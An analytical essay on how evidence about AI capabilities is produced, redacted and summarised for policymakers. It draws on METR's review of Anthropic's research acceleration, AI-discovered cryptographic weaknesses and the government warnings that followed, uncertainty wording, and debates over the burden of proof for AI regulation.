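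The staff's answer of 12 times is therefore more plausible than it sounds. Even if they overestimated their speed by as much as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial, the true figure would be about eight times. But Cotra's assumptions can fit a wide range of answers, so the agreement only weakly supports the main estimate.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but this is much more open to dispute. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raises one objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models had no such speed-up until late 2025, so nostalgebraist suggests that the company got the same benefit later.

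Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers another explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but researchers also need computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

In this model, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour if research computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if computing power doubles too. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research computing power as AI made researchers faster, and that this brings AI's share below half. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an effect of AI. If the company bought more computing power because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, some people would attribute the result to AI.

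Neither objection refutes the estimate that the pace of progress has roughly doubled. It would be a mistake to reject the acceleration until everyone agrees on its cause, but the cause matters for predicting what happens next. If the acceleration is a late gain from reasoning models, Anthropic will probably continue at a steady, faster pace, whereas if it comes from AI's help, that help could keep growing as the models improve.

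The public can check very little of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help rival developers. Cotra notes that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, so readers have to take that judgment largely on trust. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

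Choosing which evidence to publish can change the conclusion even when every statement is true. Mowshowitz writes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's models had made a single jump and then returned to their old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that much less likely. In an example from Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Most readers would take that wording in the public report to mean a factor well below 1.97.

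### Remedies

Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a system's result on every test question, along with the features of the question that might affect the result. Anyone could then look for failures that don't show up in the average score. When they wrote in 2023, one analysis had found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. Desai and colleagues have since released this kind of data for all their benchmarks and models, so other researchers can challenge their analysis without paying to run 53 models again.

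Fuller reporting has drawbacks. Labelling every question takes work, and splitting results into small groups produces false alarms. If a system were equally good on 20 kinds of question, testing each kind at the 5% level would still have about a 64% chance of flagging at least one as different. Publishing the questions also lets companies train on them, deliberately or not, as the problems with SWE-bench Verified showed. Testers could publish the results and labels for every question but keep some of the questions private. When a company won't release the evidence at all, it helps to have a list like METR's of which evidence it could discuss despite the redactions and which it could not.

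Opponents could also design tests together, agreeing beforehand on the tasks, how much help the model gets, and what each side would conclude from each possible result. This might have saved linguists some of the argument over whether to test grammar with prompts or probabilities. A critic involved in Apple's study would probably have noticed its impossible river-crossing puzzles before publication. The approach would suit the dispute about Anthropic well, because METR and nostalgebraist could write down now how fast they expect its scores to rise over the next year. Joint tests take time to arrange, though, and won't settle disagreements about what a model ought to do.

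Using several kinds of evidence for one claim can protect against the weaknesses of each. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample and wording. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own evaluations supported it and nobody had reported the model automating a key field.

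Several measurements provide less evidence than they seem to if they share a flaw. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI progress for acceleration and found strong evidence of it in three. But one of those three combines many benchmarks and another combines only mathematics benchmarks, so they probably overlap. At Anthropic, the benchmark scores, interviews and polls all came from the company or its employees. METR's own tests of public models are a valuable check because they come from outside the company, although they too work best on tasks that a computer can grade.

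## What reaches policymakers

By the time an AI result reaches officials, several people have usually summarised it, and any of them may have dropped a qualification that matters. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering as a future standard. The other was on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

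The OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. One entry, *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (OECD, 2026), lists HAWK among "widely used encryption standards", although it was only a candidate standard and nobody had deployed it. Another, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (OECD, 2026), treats the work as a sign that AI and future quantum computers could break Bitcoin's cryptography. Bitcoin doesn't use HAWK, and its signatures use different mathematics. The OECD warns readers not to report the entries as its official views, but a policymaker who searches for recent incidents may read nothing else about HAWK.

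### The lattice papers of November 30

Most encryption on the internet depends on RSA or elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. NIST has therefore adopted "post-quantum" replacements, including ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with proofs in Lean. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind these two standards.

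Anthropic had sent the results to several cryptographers two weeks earlier. Their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), had just formed and has 21 members, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). CIRG released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the day of publication.

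The attack matters because of how its cost grows. The lattices have structured components of size n. For a fixed number of components, the number of steps grows roughly like

n^(c log₂ n) = 2^(c (log₂ n)²)

where c is a constant. Cryptographers had expected that doubling n would roughly double the exponent. Under the new attack, going from n = 256 to n = 512 raises it only from 64c to 81c, or by 27%.

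This formula doesn't give a number of steps without a value for c. Both standards use n = 256. If c were 1, breaking them would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, which would be alarming. CIRG estimated that even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, so c would have to be above 15. The panel called the scale of the attack "galactic". It made the estimate with help from AI models and did not prove it as a theorem, but the margin is so large that the estimate could be badly wrong without putting the standards in danger today.

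The advice was consistent. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told organisations that already use the new standards to do nothing for now, since people make mistakes when they replace cryptography in a hurry. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Anthropic said its results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, but this is compatible with the other advice, because an attack that is useless today can still suggest where a better one might come from.

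### The warnings of December 2 to 5

Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a warning on a different subject, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies judged, in consultation with those companies, that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". They referred to "Super Intelligence" throughout. The US government currently uses this name for all AI, but a foreign reader could easily mistake it for a claim about how capable the models are.

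In a separate release on the same day, NSA officials called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". They told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, but named no company, model or affected algorithm. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used on websites. Eight technology companies backed the government's call. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

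The agencies' wording changed when it was reported. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) opens by saying the government warned that AI is getting closer to cracking the encryption behind "all of modern life", but the agencies had written "some cryptography". *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented the two American announcements as a contradiction. They don't have to conflict, because replacing cryptography takes years, so a threat that is years away can be a reason to start now. Another reason is that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later.

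The phrase "immediate and widespread" caused a subtler problem. The agencies' sentence leaves room for a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but distant. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the British prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment, and describes the danger as neither imminent nor pervasive. That is a stronger reassurance than the American agencies gave, because it rules out both of those cases.

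On December 3, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, cleared up part of the confusion. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the discovery is "new" and "valid" and concerns different algorithms from those in the lattice papers. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack needs a quantum computer. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

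That evening, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the statement seems to address the published lattice papers but not the private disclosures. NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms. Its final timetable, published only five weeks earlier, had allowed some of them until 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

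Outsiders tried to work out the rest, and Soghoian collects their guesses as of December 4. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, which the government had briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use this word differently from most people. They can call a system broken when an attack is faster than its designers promised, even if the attack would take too much computation to run in practice.

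On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement reporting that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies confirmed that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

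### What anyone could check

| | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | Certain structured lattices, at sizes far beyond those in use | Unnamed algorithms in current use |
| Open to the public | Papers, Lean proofs and CIRG's assessment | Announcements and the companies' later behaviour |
| Open to officials | The same | Private disclosures from the companies |
| Known failures | No better non-quantum attack on the main lattice systems | None disclosed |

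Lean makes the lattice theorems unusually easy to check, but a familiar problem remains, which is that the code can prove something different from what the prose claims. The blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Number 10, 2026) notes that the formal proofs do not match every published claim. Officials most wanted to know whether an attack is practical, and they needed the panel for that because Lean can't show it.

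Readers have to take the withheld findings on trust. Two rival companies have reported weaknesses, but they haven't said that they found the same one, so their reports may not amount to a replication. Whitehouse's use of the word "valid" is better evidence, although the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Anthropic and OpenAI have also moved the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is some evidence too, because moving the date is expensive and would be an odd thing to do over a trivial result.

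As Soghoian understands it, the cryptographers who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so there is none of the independent criticism that made the lattice papers easy to judge. The companies could keep the method secret and still prove that an attack works, for example by recovering the secret key that matches a public one. But a demonstration would reveal which algorithm is weak, and the companies could give one only if the attack were already practical.

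The joint statement leaves out the models' names, the cost, the number of attempts and how much the researchers helped. Defenders can decide to replace a weak algorithm without these details, because one valid attack is reason enough, but they need them to decide how fast to move. Few others could repeat the discovery soon if it took an unreleased model and months of work by leading cryptographers, but the first half of 2027 may be too late if a public model could do it in a weekend. The government may have these details, but businesses setting their own deadlines don't.

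CIRG asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic's failure to find better non-quantum attacks on lattices is useful evidence that lattice-based systems are secure, but that evidence is much stronger if Anthropic made 10,000 serious attempts than if it made ten.

### Wording capability and uncertainty

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the most ambitious attempt to summarise such evidence for governments. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts helped to write it. The report includes several qualifications that press summaries tend to omit. It describes capabilities as "jagged", meaning that a model can do very hard tasks and fail at some simple ones, and warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system will perform in use.

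They are less precise about success rates. They write that agents can "reliably" complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. That figure matches METR's 80% time horizon for the best models of late 2025, so "reliably" appears to allow one failure in five. Few software engineers would use the word that way. The figure also became outdated quickly, since horizons that double every 3.6 months would grow nearly sevenfold in the ten months from February to December.

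The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a stricter system. It ties words to probabilities, so that "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "unlikely" at most 33%. It grades confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Two people can give the same probability with very different confidence. A statistician can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, while someone who gives a 50% chance that AI will break a particular cipher by 2030 may have no idea.

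Warnings about AI often omit how likely the threat is. In June 2026, intelligence agencies wrote that the timeline for AI-powered cyberattacks "is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. A reader could take that as near certainty or as a worst case worth preparing for.

Fixed definitions of probability terms have limited effect because readers apply their own. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the estimate, meant odds of about 65%, but later found that his colleagues had meant anything from 20% to 80%. David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's terms in 2009 and found that readers took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intended and "very unlikely" a higher one. They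 found the same pattern in 24 countries in a 2014 study. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning, though many still missed it.

Where a number exists, an AI report could include it without adding much length. Instead of "reliably", it could say that a model "succeeds on about 80% of tasks that take a programmer half an hour". It would be harder to put a probability on an AI-enabled catastrophe, and a made-up 7% could mislead readers more than saying "we don't know".

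### How much proof a policy should need

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. The companies put the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, whereas mathematicians put it on whoever claims to have a theorem.

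In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument that the burden of proof should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. A manufacturer needs much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug would kill people.

A simple version of this puts a number on the threshold. If precautions cost C and prevent a loss L, which would otherwise happen with probability p, they are worth taking when

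p × L > C, or p > C / L

If replacing a country's cryptography early costs $1 billion and being caught unprepared would cost $50 billion, a 2% chance of a practical attack is enough to justify replacing it early. If rushing raises the cost of replacement to $3 billion, the threshold rises to 6%. Soghoian worries mainly about the cost of rushing, since a hurried upgrade can knock important systems offline. This calculation ignores the option of waiting to learn more, which is valuable when evidence will arrive soon and delay does little harm.

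Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let officials weigh the consequences, which is roughly what the IPCC tries to do. Heather Douglas answered in 2000 that scientists make judgments about error earlier, when they decide what to count as data. In her main example, research on dioxin, pathologists disagreed about which of the same slides of rat livers contained tumours. Calling the doubtful slides tumours makes needless regulation more likely but poisoning less likely. AI testers make similar choices when they decide whether a partly successful attack counts, or when to stop trying to elicit an ability. Douglas is right that reporting a probability can't remove these choices, but testers can state them so that officials with different priorities can redo the count.

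AI researchers mostly disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should produce more evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about safety, protect outside researchers who look for flaws, and monitor harm after release.

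Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell also favour producing evidence, but they are warier of the slogan "evidence-based policy". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they argue that the available evidence is skewed, because companies control much of it and because researchers find it easier to study harms that are measurable and have happened before. A high standard of proof therefore favours whoever benefits from delay. They point to tobacco companies, which kept calling for more research, and quote a 1969 industry memo that said "Doubt is our product". They list 15 goals for regulation that would mainly help governments find out what is going on, such as requiring companies to document their models and report incidents.

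The two groups would therefore support many of the same disclosure rules. Casper and colleagues have the better argument about those rules, since it makes little sense to demand proof of danger before requiring companies to release the information that could provide it. Their argument is weaker when applied to costly restrictions, because a skewed record can hide reassuring as well as alarming evidence.

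The cryptography warnings partly support both. Companies and intelligence agencies held all the important evidence, as Casper and colleagues would expect. But the government acted within days of its announcement, and hardly anyone objected that the public had seen no proof. This was an easy case because quantum computers had already given everyone a reason to switch. Secret evidence would be a much weaker basis for a policy with nothing else in its favour, such as banning a kind of model.

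Campaigners and sceptics can both quote expert disagreement selectively. In a 2023 New York Times essay, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote that half of more than 700 researchers surveyed put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from AI at 10% or more. They left out that only about 17% of those invited had replied, and that not every respondent got that question. The median answer to a differently worded question in the same survey was 5%. A sceptic who quoted only that answer as evidence that most researchers consider disaster very unlikely would be leaving out just as much.

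Opponents of regulation more often treat disagreement as a reason to wait. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, partly because it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He asked a group of experts, including several who later wrote with Bommasani, to produce one. Asking for evidence delayed legislation by a year, but it also led to a different law, which Newsom signed in 2025. That law will produce more evidence by requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

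### The evidence that rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one of the more demanding sets of rules. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories promise scientifically rigorous, reproducible evaluations with construct validity. Testers must try to draw out a model's abilities about as well as a realistic attacker could, and the company must normally bring in independent evaluators.

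The code sets much stricter requirements for method than for results. Like the *Daubert* factors that American judges use, it has no general pass mark, so companies largely set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk. They send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. Withholding the full reports makes sense when they contain dangerous details, but outsiders then depend on the AI Office to notice a weak test, much as readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic depend on METR.

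Six companies that made voluntary commitments under the White House accord of September 2026 have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported on December 3. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, so some auditors may start before they know what standard to apply. An audit of controls can show whether a company follows its own procedures. Unless the standards also require tests of the models, a company could pass without anyone outside it learning what its models can do.

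### A model briefing

A short note can include everything in Tao's template, plus the date and a statement of confidence. The HAWK attack is a good subject for such a note because outsiders can verify it. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see it recover the keys within hours.

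Even so, the usual summary is easy to misread. CyberScoop reports that the attack cuts HAWK's effective key strength in half. Strength is an exponent, so halving it reduces the work needed for a break by far more than half. Anthropic estimates, according to The Hacker News (2026), that breaking the smallest version now takes 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. For the middle version, the work falls from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ steps, which is still far too much for anyone to attempt. A briefing for officials could read as follows.

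> In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme then under review as a possible US standard. Several copies of the model worked with a human researcher for about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The attack makes the smallest version of HAWK about 67 million times easier to break. We have very high confidence in this because outsiders can confirm it by running the code. The two larger versions remain impractical to attack. No deployed system used HAWK, so nobody needs to replace anything. We don't know the model's success rate. Anthropic published the two strongest attacks it had found, so this result does not show how often the model would succeed against other schemes. We have low confidence about what it could have done without the researcher. Companies have built stronger models since July, so we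 treat this result as a minimum for what AI can do now.
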